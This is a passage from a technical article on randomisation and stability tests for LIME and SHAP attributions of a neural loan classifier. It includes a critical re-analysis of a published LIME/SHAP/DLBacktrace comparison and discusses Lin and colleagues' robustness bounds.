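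Binning also creates jumps. A feature value 0.67 standard deviations above the average has a factor of 0.43, and one 0.68 above has a factor of 1.70. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that binning adds a source of randomness specific to tabular data, because LIME samples quartiles first and then has to turn them back into actual values for the network.

To compare LIME with SHAP, the tester can switch off binning and multiply each of LIME's slopes by the applicant's distance from the average for that feature. The two methods then agree on a linear model. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes the least-squares problems behind LIME and Kernel SHAP as very close, one difference being that Kernel SHAP doesn't use binning. But if a lender shows its customers explanations based on quartiles, the tester should test that setting, since results for slopes may not apply to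 it.

LIME also returns only ten coefficients by default, so it leaves out features in tables with more than ten. If a table has 20 features and the tester fills the gaps with zeros, ten features in each list have a score of zero. Two unrelated selections share five of these zeros on average, which raises the similarity of absolute scores. Setting the feature selection to "none" keeps all features.

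LIME also sorts its coefficients by absolute size. Before comparing two explanations, the tester must use the feature numbers returned with the coefficients to put them back in column order. Otherwise, the rank correlation between their absolute values will always be 1, regardless of the models.

### LIME: kernel width, samples and seed

LIME's default kernel width σ for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 3.35 for 20 columns. When the features are binned, the squared distance is the number of features whose quartile has changed. Under the kernel formula of Ribeiro and colleagues, a copy that differs from the applicant in all 20 features still has a weight of

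exp(−20 / 3.35²) = 0.17

compared with 1 for an identical copy. The result is the same for any number of columns, because the default width grows with the square root of that number. The default explanation is therefore not very local. Without binning, LIME also draws its copies around the average of the training data rather than around the applicant, unless the user changes this setting.

There is no accepted rule for choosing a better width. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a highly non-linear model needs a small width, but that choosing one is difficult, if not impossible, when the shape of the model's decision surface is unknown. SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* shows that the width can matter a lot even in a simulation with one feature that is pure noise and one that has a wave-shaped effect.

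The kernel width should be the same before and after randomisation. The default width stays the same because it depends only on the number of columns, and LIME takes the averages, standard deviations and quartiles from the training data, not from the model, as the package's tutorial shows. But the same width can affect the two models differently. A network with small random weights may be almost linear, so that any width gives the same coefficients, while the trained network's function has bends that a wide kernel averages out. Repeating the test with half and twice the width shows whether the conclusion depends on it.

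The number of samples, 5,000 by default, determines how much LIME's coefficients vary between runs. In *S-LIME* (2021), repeated runs on one patient in a breast-cancer dataset, with the same random forest of 500 trees, selected different features. A larger sample reduces the variation, but one can't know in advance how large it has to be.

A trial run can be used to estimate the correlation between runs at a larger sample size, because the variance of the sampling noise is inversely proportional to the number of samples. If two runs with 5,000 samples have a correlation of 0.8, noise accounts for a fifth of the total variance, which is a quarter of the stable variance. With 20,000 samples, the noise falls to a sixteenth of the stable variance, and the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 1/16) = 0.94. The formula holds for Pearson's coefficient when there are many features, and only approximately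 for Spearman's.

Fixing the random seed makes a run reproducible but not more accurate. It can also mislead the tester, because repeat similarity measured with the same seed in both runs is 1 by construction. Even with a fixed seed, LIME draws from one stream of random numbers, so an applicant's explanation depends on how many others the program explained before. It is safer to build a new explainer for each row, with a recorded seed that differs between the runs.

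### SHAP: variant, background and regularisation

"SHAP" can refer to several programs, and a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it. Deep SHAP, an extension of the DeepLIFT method, computes scores layer by layer with approximate rules and is much faster than Kernel SHAP. A third variant, which the documentation calls expected gradients, averages gradients at points between the applicant's row and reference rows sampled from the background data. Kernel SHAP is the better starting point for a small loan model because it can't give different scores to networks with identical outputs. Deep SHAP is worth testing separately if the lender uses it.

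Kernel SHAP automatically sets the number of feature subsets to twice the number of features plus 2,048. With 11 features this is 2,070, enough to cover all 2,046 subsets other than the empty and full ones, so the result has no sampling noise if the background data stay the same. With 20 features, 2,088 subsets are only 0.2% of the total. The R package kernelshap calculates exact values by default only for up to eight features.

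Since version 0.47.0 of the package, Kernel SHAP, like LIME, has limited the number of features by default, keeping the ten most important and setting the rest to zero. Before that, an automatic rule selected features only if the program had sampled less than 20 per cent of the possible subsets. The same code can therefore give different similarity scores in different versions. For a model with 20 features, the tester should set the regularisation option to "num_features(20)".

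If the tester draws new background rows for the randomised model, part of the change in the explanation will come from the new rows. The tester should draw the rows once, save them and use them for every model. Only the expected value has to be recomputed for each model, because it depends on the model as well as the rows.

According to the SHAP documentation, 100 background rows give a good Deep SHAP estimate and 1,000 give a very good one. The standard error of the estimate falls with the square root of the number of rows, so going from 100 to 1,000 reduces the typical error by a factor of about three and takes ten times as long. The documentation gives this square-root rate for the variance, but the variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows.

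The choice of background rows considerably affects how much computation the test needs. With 20 features and 100 background rows, Kernel SHAP evaluates the network 2,088 × 100 = 208,800 times per applicant. The pseudocode explains 100 applicants with 81 models (the trained one and four altered ones in each of 20 draws), which takes about 1.7 billion evaluations, not counting the repeat runs. LIME with 5,000 samples needs about 40 million. Kernel SHAP would need only about 17 million with a single background row containing the average of each feature, but using that row would change the scores for a network, though not for a linear model.

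### Explaining the score or the probability

The loan classifier's score is f(x) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logit of its probability p. LIME in classification mode expects probabilities, while Kernel SHAP explains whatever number the user's function returns.

The raw score is a better choice than the probability for a randomisation test. The curve that converts scores to probabilities is nearly flat at high scores, so when the score rises from 6 to 8, the probability rises only from 0.9975 to 0.9997. A trained network may put many applicants in this flat region, while a network with small random weights gives everyone a probability near 0.5, where the curve is steep and nearly straight. Attributions computed on the probability scale would therefore change both because the network lost what it had learned and because applicants moved to another part of the curve.

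Kernel SHAP has a logit option for functions that return probabilities, but its results differ slightly from those of explaining the score directly. The code in Alibi's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP* shows that the base value is the logit of the average probability. Suppose the background data consist of two applicants with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.98. Their average score is 1.95, but the logit of their average probability is 1.05.

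The simplest solution is to give both packages the same function, which returns f(x) itself. LIME then has to run in regression mode, and SHAP should use its default "identity" link. Because f(x) is a single score, there is no class to select.

### Categories spread over several columns

One-hot encoding can add many columns to a table. In Alibi's census example, 8 of the 12 features are categorical, and they take up 45 of the model's 49 input columns. If the tester explains all 49 columns, most of the scores belong to categories that don't apply to the person being classified.

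Alibi compares two remedies. One is to explain every column and add up the scores for each feature. The other is to group a feature's columns, so that Kernel SHAP replaces all of them at once with the values from a background row. Both methods ranked the 12 features in the same order by average absolute score. But the model was a logistic regression, in which each column's effect on the log-odds doesn't depend on the other columns, so agreement was to be expected.

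The two can differ in a neural network. Replacing columns one at a time creates applicants who want a loan for two purposes, or for none, and the network's outputs for them affect the explanation. Replacing the whole group at once always produces a real category. According to Alibi, grouping can also reduce the variance of the estimates. The software's current documentation, Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, shows that no groups are set by default, so the user has to supply them.

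For LIME, the user specifies which columns are categorical. These must contain whole-number codes, and LIME treats every other column as continuous. The network expects the expanded columns instead, so the tester can write a function that takes the original 12 features, expands the categories and runs the network. Kernel SHAP can use the same function, so both methods return one score for each of the 12 features.

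The grouping also changes what counts as a high similarity. For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of Spearman's coefficient is 0.14 with 49 columns and 0.30 with 12 features, so a coefficient of 0.3 would be unusual with the 49 columns but not with the 12 features.

### Three controls

A score from the randomised network is hard to interpret on its own, so we compare it with scores from three controls where we know the answer, all run through the same code.

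The most important measurement is repeat similarity, the score between two runs on the unchanged model. A score of 0.55 after randomisation means that the explanation has barely changed if LIME's repeat similarity is 0.6, but that it has changed a lot if repeat similarity is 0.98. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines an explanation as stable if repeated calls under the same conditions give statistically equal results.

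The randomised model needs a repeat run too, since LIME may be noisier on one model than on the other. If r₁ is the repeat similarity on the trained model and r₂ the one on the randomised model, independent noise reduces the score to

observed similarity = noise-free similarity × √(r₁r₂)

With r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.67, so an observed similarity of 0.5 would correspond to a noise-free similarity of 0.75. This correction, too, is exact only for Pearson's coefficient and many features. When either repeat similarity is low, the correction becomes unreliable, and taking more samples is better.

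With more than two runs, some researchers summarise the agreement by Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 to 1. *BayLIME* (2020), which proposes a Bayesian version of LIME, uses it for this purpose. W isn't directly comparable with Spearman's coefficient, because the average coefficient between pairs of m runs is

(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

A W of 0.5 thus corresponds to an average coefficient of 0.44 with ten runs but 0 with two. Since W depends only on ranks, two explanations that put the features in the same order count as identical even if their scores are very different. *BayLIME* therefore adds a second measure, based on how much each feature's score varies across the runs.

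Repeat similarity should be reported for individual applicants as well as on average. In experiments with image classifiers, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that LIME's explanations often changed with the random seed, and that accuracy scores averaged over the dataset didn't reflect how sensitive individual explanations were to such settings. They also found that the number of regions into which LIME divided an image affected one accuracy measure about 130 times as much as the seed did. Although these results are for images, the grouping of columns plays a similar role in a table, so a stable repeat run doesn't mean that the other settings are harmless.

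The second control is a random attribution, which draws new scores for every run and ignores both the model and the applicant. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) included such a baseline in its comparison of explanation methods, alongside LIME and Kernel SHAP. In a randomisation test, the random attribution's signed score should average zero, with the spread expected by chance. Its repeat similarity is also zero, which distinguishes it from a method that works.

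The third control is an attribution that depends on the applicant but not on the model, such as each feature's distance from its average. It has to score exactly 1 after every randomisation. If it doesn't, the code has mixed up rows or columns, or has changed the data between runs. In the four-feature example, this control returns (1, 2, −1, 0.5), which has a signed rank correlation of 0.6 with the correct SHAP scores, so an explanation can look quite plausible even when it has nothing to do with the model.

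### Why more applicants don't reduce the uncertainty

All the applicants in one pass of the loop share one randomised network, so a confidence interval computed as if 1,000 applicants were 1,000 independent experiments will be far too narrow.

Suppose the average score varies between networks with a standard deviation of s₁, and the applicants' scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of s₂. With R networks and n applicants for each, the standard error of the overall average is

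√(s₁² / R + s₂² / (Rn))

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2. With one network and 1,000 applicants, the standard error is 0.2, although the usual formula gives 0.006. Using twenty networks with 50 applicants each requires the same number of explanations of randomised models but reduces the standard error to 0.045.

The tester should therefore average over the applicants first and treat the 20 averages as the data. A 95 per cent interval is their mean plus or minus 2.09 times their standard deviation divided by √20, here about 0.09 on either side. The interval applies only to the chosen applicants. When some averages cluster near 1 and others near −1, as they can after a change to the output layer, the tester should show all 20, because the interval would be centred between the clusters, where none of the averages lie.

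To compare LIME with SHAP, or one setting with another, it helps to use the same randomised networks for both and calculate the difference within each draw. Variation that affects both equally then cancels out.

Training the same architecture again from a different starting point gives another model, which may rely on other features, and repeated draws of random weights don't capture this variation. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that many explanations of text classifiers, including LIME's, depended on the seed used for training. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reported the same problem in simulations with tabular data, where models with nearly identical accuracy could have markedly different explanations. One trained network is therefore enough for a claim about a single loan classifier, but a claim about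 LIME or SHAP on loan classifiers in general needs several, each with its own set of random draws.

### Failures and how to recognise them

Most programming errors in this test produce scores that look like valid results. A high similarity may mean that the attribution method doesn't depend on the parameters, or that the program explained the original model instead of the changed one. The controls and a few checks on the model's output can usually distinguish the two.

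| Failure | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer still uses the trained model | Similarity stays at the repeat level for every layer, even after full randomisation | SHAP scores should add up to the new model's output minus its average output on the background data |
| The loop alters the original network | Scores fall in the order in which the loop visits the layers | The predictions of f should be the same before and after the test |
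| The randomised output is constant | Scores near zero, undefined correlations | Spread of g(x) across applicants |
| The program explains another class | Signed similarity flips for some applicants, absolute similarity doesn't | Fix the class, or explain the raw score |
| The code compares sorted lists | The absolute coefficient is always 1, even for the random control | Restore the column order |
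| The network is in training mode | The same applicant gets different predictions on successive calls | Switch to evaluation mode |

A constant output is especially common on the probability scale. If the random weights are too large, the scores become so extreme that the computer rounds the probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, any score above about 18 gives a probability of exactly 1. If the weights are too small, every probability is close to 0.5. In either case the explanation consists of zeros or tiny rounding errors. A rank correlation treats these errors as a normal ranking, and because that ranking is unrelated to the original, the result looks like high sensitivity. If all the attributions are exactly zero, the correlation is undefined, and many programs drop it from the average without a warning, so the tester should report how many correlations were undefined.

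The four-feature example shows how much a change in the explained class can affect the result. Suppose the average score is zero and the model predicts repayment when the score is positive. The trained network gives the applicant 3.25 and predicts repayment. With the new output weights, it gives −3.75 and predicts default. With the `top_labels` option, which its tutorial uses, LIME explains the class with the highest probability, so it would explain repayment before randomisation and default afterwards. With two classes, switching the explained class reverses the sign of every feature's score, so SHAP scores treated the same way would be (1.5, 2, 0.5, −0.25) instead of (−1.5, −2, −0.5, 0.25). Their rank correlation with the original explanation would be 0.8 instead of −0.8. Deep SHAP has a similar option called `ranked_outputs`.

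According to the SHAP documentation, dropout and batch normalisation behave differently in training mode. Dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch. Repeat similarity is a good way to detect active dropout, because a method that does no sampling of its own, such as the plain gradient, should score exactly 1 when dropout is off.

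## Checking a published comparison of LIME, SHAP and DLBacktrace on loan data

The four-layer loan classifier comes from a paper in which Sankarapu and colleagues at AryaXAI compared LIME and SHAP with their own method, DLBacktrace. The paper appeared in November 2024, with a revised version in February 2025. DLBacktrace has the best results on a test called MPRT, but the paper's description of that test doesn't fit the numbers in its table.

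### The method and the results

DLBacktrace passes relevance back from the output to the input features, much like layer-wise relevance propagation, but handles positive and negative contributions separately. It needs no background data or randomly altered copies of the applicant's data, so two runs on the same network and applicant give identical scores.

The comparison used 1,024 loans from the Lending Club test set. The network had an accuracy of 0.89 and a weighted F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision and recall for each class, and the weighted version averages the classes by size. A network that reached the same accuracy by predicting repayment for every loan would have a weighted F1 of 0.84, so this network had learned something that randomising its parameters could destroy.

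| Score | LIME | SHAP | DLBacktrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPRT, fc1 | 0.934 | 0.718 | 0.579 |
| MPRT, fc2 | 0.933 | 0.65 | 0.561 |
| MPRT, fc3 | 0.933 | 0.699 | 0.557 |
| MPRT, fc4 | 0.933 | 0.669 | 0.552 |
| MPRT, mean | 0.933 | 0.684 | 0.562 |
| Complexity | 2.57 | 1.234 | 2.201 |

Sankarapu and colleagues treat lower values as better on both measures, so DLBacktrace ranks first on MPRT and SHAP first on complexity. They conclude from the MPRT scores that DLBacktrace offers "improved interpretability and robustness in explainability".

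Developers who test their own method usually know how to configure it, and may pay less attention to the settings of the methods they compare it with. But the paper also reports unfavorable results for DLBacktrace. On a text classifier, DLBacktrace ranked fourth of seven methods on the main summary measure, scoring 15.3 compared with 53.5 for Integrated Gradients.

### What MPRT probably stands for

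If MPRT were the paper's "Maximal Perturbation Robustness Test", a measure of tolerance to disturbed inputs, higher values should be better, because a method that tolerates larger disturbances is more stable. There would also be no reason to report separate values for fc1 to fc4. The table's caption calls the values feature contributions across layers, but LIME sees only the network's outputs, so it has no contribution to report for fc2. For image classifiers, the paper already uses another measure based on disturbed inputs, Max-Sensitivity.

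The numbers look much more like results of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, in which each layer gets a similarity score and lower is better. Xplique's documentation describes its version of the test this way, with scores from −1 to 1. Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started with Tabular Data* also pairs parameter randomisation with complexity, as the loan table does. Judging by the table's layout and the direction of the scores, Sankarapu and colleagues probably ran the randomisation test and expanded the abbreviation wrongly.

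xai_evals, a Python package from the same team, doesn't clear up the question. It describes MPRT as the effect of disturbed features on the model's prediction and treats higher values as better. The package offers MPRT only for image models and calculates the score with Quantus. Since the Quantus score measures how similar explanations remain after randomisation, a user who follows the package's description would mistake a bad result for a good one.

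A March 2026 copy of the README for Sankarapu and colleagues' code repository, which they now maintain under the name Lexsi Labs, contained no MPRT results. Its benchmarks cover only speed, with version 2 of DLBacktrace explaining a language model 20 to 1,400 times faster than version 1, depending on text length. One would need the original evaluation script to confirm which test produced the loan table.

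The meaning of the scores decides which method did best:

| What the score might measure | Better direction | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of explanations after randomising a layer | Lower | DLBacktrace |
| Largest input disturbance before the explanation changes | Higher | LIME |
| Change in the explanation after a fixed input disturbance | Lower | DLBacktrace |
| Effect of disturbed features on the prediction | Higher | LIME |

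If the scores come from parameter randomisation, DLBacktrace's explanations changed the most when the network lost what it had learned. This is evidence of parameter sensitivity, not robustness. If the scores measure how much the explanations change when the input is disturbed, they could support the claim of robustness, but then the separate values for each layer make no sense. The rest of this section assumes parameter randomisation.

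### A similar score on the Titanic passenger list

LIME's similarity of 0.933 after randomisation is not necessarily a failure. The Quantus tutorial reports a higher score, 0.943, for Integrated Gradients, which depends on the network's parameters because it is calculated from the network's gradients. The tutorial trains a three-layer network to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic, then randomises one layer at a time and compares the absolute attributions using Spearman's coefficient.

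Most of this score comes from zeros in the data. The network has 12 input columns: age, fare, two counts of relatives aboard, and eight category columns for port, ticket class and sex. For a passenger who travelled alone, both counts and five of the category columns are zero. If the baseline is a row of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives these seven columns an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights are.

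We can calculate the similarity to expect if the other five columns change places at random. Ranked from the smallest score to the largest, the seven zeros share rank 4 and the others have ranks 8 to 12. The average rank is 6.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 115. The zeros contribute 7 × 2.5² = 43.75 to the covariance sum, and the other columns contribute 5 × 3.5² = 61.25 on average. The expected correlation is therefore

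(43.75 + 61.25) / 115 = 0.91

Age and fare have much larger values than the other columns. If they always rank in the top two, in either order, the expected correlation rises to 0.98. For a passenger with both kinds of relatives aboard, only five columns are zero, and randomly reordering the other seven gives an expected correlation of 0.79. The tutorial's 0.943 is therefore within the range expected even if randomisation had scrambled the ranking as much as it could.

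The same calculation applies to DLBacktrace, because a zero-valued column adds nothing to any weighted sum and should receive no relevance. However, DLBacktrace's mean score of 0.562 is too low if most of the table's values were zero and the similarity measure was a rank correlation of absolute scores. The formula for shared zeros gives that score as the chance level when about a quarter of the columns are zero. Either the loan data had few zeros after preprocessing, or Sankarapu and colleagues used another similarity measure or kept the signs.

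### LIME's four nearly identical scores

The four LIME scores differ by at most 0.001, while the SHAP scores differ by up to 0.068 and the DLBacktrace scores by up to 0.027. A method that responded to four different random changes would probably not produce such similar averages. For the single Titanic passenger, the zeros keep the expected similarity at 0.91, but randomly reordering the other columns still gives a standard deviation of 0.04.

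LIME may have kept explaining the trained network, for example because its prediction function still pointed to the original model. This would explain the pattern, since every layer would then show LIME's repeat similarity, about 0.933, with small differences from sampling noise. If the applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, an average over 1,024 of them would have a standard error of 0.0016, which is larger than the differences in the table. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the constant scores better than the alternatives.

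LIME is less likely to be truly insensitive to the parameter changes. It fits its coefficients to the network's outputs, so they should stay the same only if the outputs around the applicant hardly change, apart from a change of scale. Kernel SHAP also uses only the network's outputs, so if "SHAP" means Kernel SHAP here, its lower scores suggest that the outputs did change.

Taking absolute values could hide a reversal of all the attributions' signs after the output layer changes. That might explain a high score for fc4, but replacing fc1 mixes the features in new ways, which should also change their ranking.

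Feature scale could have a larger effect. If the network receives income in dollars and interest rates as fractions, and the random weights in fc1 are similar in size, income will dominate almost every explanation. When one feature's standard deviation is ten times another's, independent normal weights give the less variable feature the larger effect only about 6 per cent of the time. But SHAP's attributions also depend on feature scale, so scale alone doesn't explain why LIME scored so much higher.

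LIME's quartiles don't explain the score either. Their factors of 1.70 and 0.43 stay the same after randomisation, but if the weights were unrelated, these factors would produce a Pearson correlation of only about 0.3 between absolute scores. This assumes many normally distributed features on a common scale.

The choice of similarity measure could matter more if LIME's scores were all about the same size, because two lists of nearly equal positive numbers have a high cosine similarity in any order. For example, if the network had 14 inputs, LIME's complexity of 2.57 would be close to the maximum of ln 14 = 2.64, and two unrelated lists with that complexity would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9. With many more inputs, the same complexity would mean less equal scores, and the similarity between unrelated lists would be lower.

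A tester could distinguish these explanations with a few additional runs:

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| LIME still explained the trained network | Two runs on the unchanged network also score about 0.933, and full randomisation gives the same score |
| The outputs hardly changed | The trained and randomised networks give strongly correlated outputs |
| Absolute values hid reversed signs | Signed scores are close to −1 in some draws |
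| Features had very different scales | The score falls after training a network on standardised features |
| All of LIME's scores were nearly equal | Similarity stays near 0.933 when the tester shuffles one list of scores among the features |

The repeat run should come first because it needs no new network. A repeat similarity of 0.99 would show that LIME's explanations did change a little after randomisation. A repeat similarity of 0.933 would suggest that the explainer was still using the old model, and full randomisation could confirm this.

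The paper criticises LIME because random sampling can produce inconsistent explanations of the same input, but its own results show little of this. If the two runs had sampled independently, the noise would have lowered their similarity, so the score of 0.933 means either that LIME was fairly repeatable with these settings or that both runs used the same random seed.

### The gap between SHAP and DLBacktrace

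DLBacktrace scores lower than SHAP on all four layers, by 0.139, 0.089, 0.142 and 0.117. If the layers were independent experiments, a 95 per cent interval for the average difference would run from 0.08 to 0.16. In that case, the gap is unlikely to come from one unusual draw of random weights. The calculation doesn't hold for cumulative randomisation, because later scores reuse the random weights of earlier ones. It also can't show how the methods would compare on another trained network.

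Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, because DLBacktrace is deterministic and noise could only have lowered SHAP's score. If repeated SHAP runs had a similarity of 0.9 on each network, SHAP's score without noise would be about 0.76 instead of 0.684, which would widen the gap.

DLBacktrace may have an advantage in this test because it uses the individual weights. Suppose two hidden units both pass on the value of the same feature, and the output layer multiplies one by 5 and the other by −5. Their effects cancel, so the feature doesn't influence the prediction through these units. The units would correctly have no effect on Kernel SHAP's scores, but a method that handles positive and negative values separately can still send relevance through both. Changing the two weights to 2 and −2 would not change the prediction, but it could change the relevance scores. A lower MPRT score can therefore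 partly reflect weight changes that don't affect the model's behaviour.

### What the complexity scores add

Complexity here appears to be the entropy in DEEL's formula, which is higher when an explanation spreads its scores over more features. Sankarapu and colleagues refer to DLBacktrace's "higher computational complexity", but entropy doesn't measure computing time. The xai_evals documentation defines complexity differently, as the number of features with non-zero scores.

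If the entropy uses natural logarithms, raising e to each value gives the number of equally important features that would produce it. This is about 13 for LIME, 9 for DLBacktrace and 3.4 for SHAP. Ten features can give an entropy of at most 2.30, and LIME's value is higher, so its explanations must often have contained more than the default ten. A large block of zeros from that default is therefore unlikely to explain LIME's high MPRT score.

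SHAP's low complexity means its explanations concentrate on a few features, which makes them easier to read, but they may still be wrong. A method that gave the whole score to one randomly chosen feature would have a complexity of 0, lower than all three methods. If the network uses nine features about equally, an accurate explanation would have an entropy of about 2.2, and one with an entropy of 1.2 would leave out a large part of what the network does.

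### Details needed to interpret the table

The paper doesn't report several details of the test, and each could change the meaning of the scores:

| Missing detail | Why it matters here |
|---|---|
| Order of randomisation | In bottom-up order, SHAP's score of 0.669 for fc4 describes a fully random network; in top-down or independent order, only the output layer is random |
| Similarity measure and treatment of signs | DLBacktrace's 0.562 is a sizeable signed rank correlation, but it is below the 0.64 expected by chance for the cosine of absolute, normally distributed scores |
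| Random seeds and number of draws | One random network per layer can give an unusual result, however many loans the test includes |
| Confidence intervals | Readers can't tell whether SHAP's 0.718 for fc1 really differs from its 0.65 for fc2 |
| Random baseline | Random attributions would average 0 on a signed rank correlation and beat all three methods |

Anyone repeating the comparison would need to specify these choices and the DLBacktrace version, since version 2 has a new execution engine. The starting relevance matters less, because multiplying every score by 100 changes neither a correlation nor the entropy. It is 100 by default in the repository and 1 in xai_evals.

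The new run would use 50 loans and 20 random draws per layer, so it would need slightly fewer explanations of randomised networks than a run with 1,024 loans and one draw per layer.

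## Measuring stability when parameters change only slightly

A lender may store its network's weights with fewer digits to save memory, or retrain the network on another month of loans. A test of parameter stability compares the attributions before and after such a change, and they should be highly similar. The test also has to measure how much the outputs changed.

### Adding noise to one layer

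For the four-layer loan classifier, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Copy the trained network f. In the copy g, add normally distributed noise to one layer, with a standard deviation equal to a small share τ of the standard deviation of that layer's trained weights.
2. Compute f(x) and g(x) for every applicant in the test set. The output change is the standard deviation of g(x) − f(x) divided by the standard deviation of f(x).
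3. Explain each applicant with both networks, using the same settings, background rows and random seed. If a and a′ are the two attributions, the attribution change is ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores.
4. Divide the average attribution change by the output change.
5. Repeat with about 20 noise draws per layer and several values of τ.

A ratio near 1 means explanations and outputs changed by about the same percentage. The ratio makes layers comparable, because the same τ may change the outputs a lot when applied to one layer and very little when applied to another. The standard deviation in step 2 is unaffected by a constant shift of all outputs, which would change SHAP's expected value but none of its scores.

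Rounding gives an idea of realistic noise levels. Suppose the weights of fc1 have a standard deviation of 0.15 and lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Storing them in 8 bits allows 256 values and produces rounding errors with a standard deviation of about 0.001, or a τ of 0.8 per cent. Storing them in 4 bits allows only 16 values and raises τ to 13 per cent.

The shared seed in step 3 matters because sampling noise could easily hide the effect of such small changes. Two LIME attributions of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by 45 per cent on the measure in step 3. With different seeds, most of the measured change might come from sampling rather than the weights. The tester should also make LIME and SHAP return all features, because with the default limit of ten, a tiny change can swap the tenth and eleventh features and drop one score to zero.

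Rank correlation is less suitable for the ratio because it stays at exactly 1 until two features change places, then drops abruptly. It is still worth reporting separately if the lender shows applicants a ranking.

The four-feature network used earlier to check the code shows why the output change has to be measured over many applicants. Its output weights were (1, 0.5), and its SHAP scores for one applicant were (2.5, 2, −0.5, −0.75). If the output weights become (1.005, 0.535), the scores become (2.545, 2.01, −0.535, −0.77). Both sets of scores add up to 3.25, so this applicant's output hasn't changed, and dividing by a change of zero would give an infinite ratio. But other applicants' outputs have changed. If the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the output change across applicants is 2.2 per cent and the attribution change is 1.8 per cent, giving an unremarkable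 ratio of 0.82.

### When the explanation should change

Two models can make the same predictions on a dataset and still use different features. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) constructed such a pair in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Their data had four features, and the first two were always identical. One logistic regression had the weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and the other (0, 5, 3, 1), so their predictions matched for every possible row of the dataset.

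In a loan table, the two identical features might be annual income and monthly income times twelve. For an applicant 1 standard deviation above the average, the usual version of SHAP, which treats features as independent, gives annual income a score of 5 on the log-odds scale in the first model and 0 in the second. These scores are correct as a measure of which column each model uses, which a data engineer needs to know to work out what happens when the monthly column breaks.

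The conditional version of SHAP fills in absent features with values that fit the known ones. Either income column determines the other, so each column gets 2.5 in both models. An applicant who wants to know whether income counted may prefer this answer. Lin and colleagues also found that, with identical features, the conditional Shapley values of the two models were almost equal, whereas filling in absent features independently of the known ones could produce large differences. The advantage of the conditional version shrank as they made the two features less correlated, because the models then disagreed on more of the data.

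An attribution that changes when the predictions do not is therefore not always faulty. The tester can compare the outputs of f and g on both real applicants and the rows that LIME or SHAP generates. If the outputs agree on real applicants but differ on the generated rows, the two models have probably learned to combine the features differently, and the explanation reflects this. If the outputs agree on both, the LIME and SHAP attributions should not change much.

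### How far SHAP scores can move

Lin and colleagues turned the last point into a theorem. It covers removal-based attributions, which remove sets of features, record the output for each set and combine these outputs into scores. Suppose the outputs of f and f′ never differ by more than ε. For Shapley values with d features,

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d · ε

The value v(S) is an average of model outputs, so it can't change by more than ε. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and each difference can change by at most 2ε. Each feature's score can therefore change by at most 2ε, and summing the squares of these changes over all d features gives the bound.

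If two networks' probabilities never differ by more than 0.01, each SHAP score can change by at most 0.02. Two features whose scores are more than 0.04 apart therefore keep their order, while features with closer scores may swap, even if both explanations are exact. With 20 features, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores is at most 0.09.

Plain gradients have no such bound. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.01, but changes its slope by up to 10. Lin and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered networks slightly and obtained almost any gradient explanation they wanted.

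The theorem depends on how the program fills in absent features. With a baseline or independently drawn values, ε is the largest difference over all possible inputs, including impossible applicants. With conditional values, only realistic inputs count. Lin and colleagues also cover models that agree only in one region of the input space. If a share Q of the filled-in rows falls in that region, then

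|v(S) − v′(S)| ≤ ε · Q + 2B · (1 − Q)

where B is the largest absolute output of either model. With ε = 0.01, B = 1 and Q = 0.7, the limit is 0.61, or 0.31 if one uses the fact that two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Either is far too large to be useful. Slack and colleagues exploited this gap to build models that hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP.

The theorem assumes that the program computes every v(S) exactly. Raw scores from a loan model pose another problem, because the scores of two networks with slightly different weights can differ by any amount far from the data. A practical solution is to set ε to the largest difference between the two networks' scores on the rows that SHAP evaluated. The same proof works as long as both runs use the same background rows and all feature sets. A SHAP value that changes by more than 2ε then points to a programming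 error.

The same argument applies to LIME if its linear model uses ones and zeros for present and absent features and has no complexity penalty. Its coefficients are then also a fixed linear combination of the outputs, so a small change in the outputs again limits the change in the attributions. But the constant in this bound depends on the kernel, and Lin and colleagues give no general formula for the exponential kernel that LIME uses. Their results for Shapley values apply to LIME only with particular kernels. The theorem does not cover LIME with slopes for continuous features or with automatic feature selection.

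Lin and colleagues conclude that attributions should stay similar after accurate quantisation (rounding the weights) or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). This follows from the theorem, but they didn't test it. "Accurate" must also mean close outputs on the generated rows, so a distilled model that imitates the original only on real applicants doesn't meet the condition for ordinary SHAP.

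An upper limit can't show that an explanation changes enough when a model loses what it learned. Lin and colleagues tested this separately with top-down randomisation, on data that included a table of 4,898 white wines with 11 features. Across ten random seeds, the correlations for removal-based methods fell to nearly zero once the whole network was random, while those for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input stayed around 0.5. This is direct evidence that SHAP can respond strongly to the parameters of a tabular network. The contrast with Integrated Gradients is harder to interpret, because the two methods return identical scores on a linear model with the same baseline. The gap must come from the network's non-linearity or from settings such as the baseline and the treatment of signs.

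### Sensitivity consistency

Another approach is to check whether the weights that matter most for the prediction also matter most for the explanation. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposed a score for this agreement.

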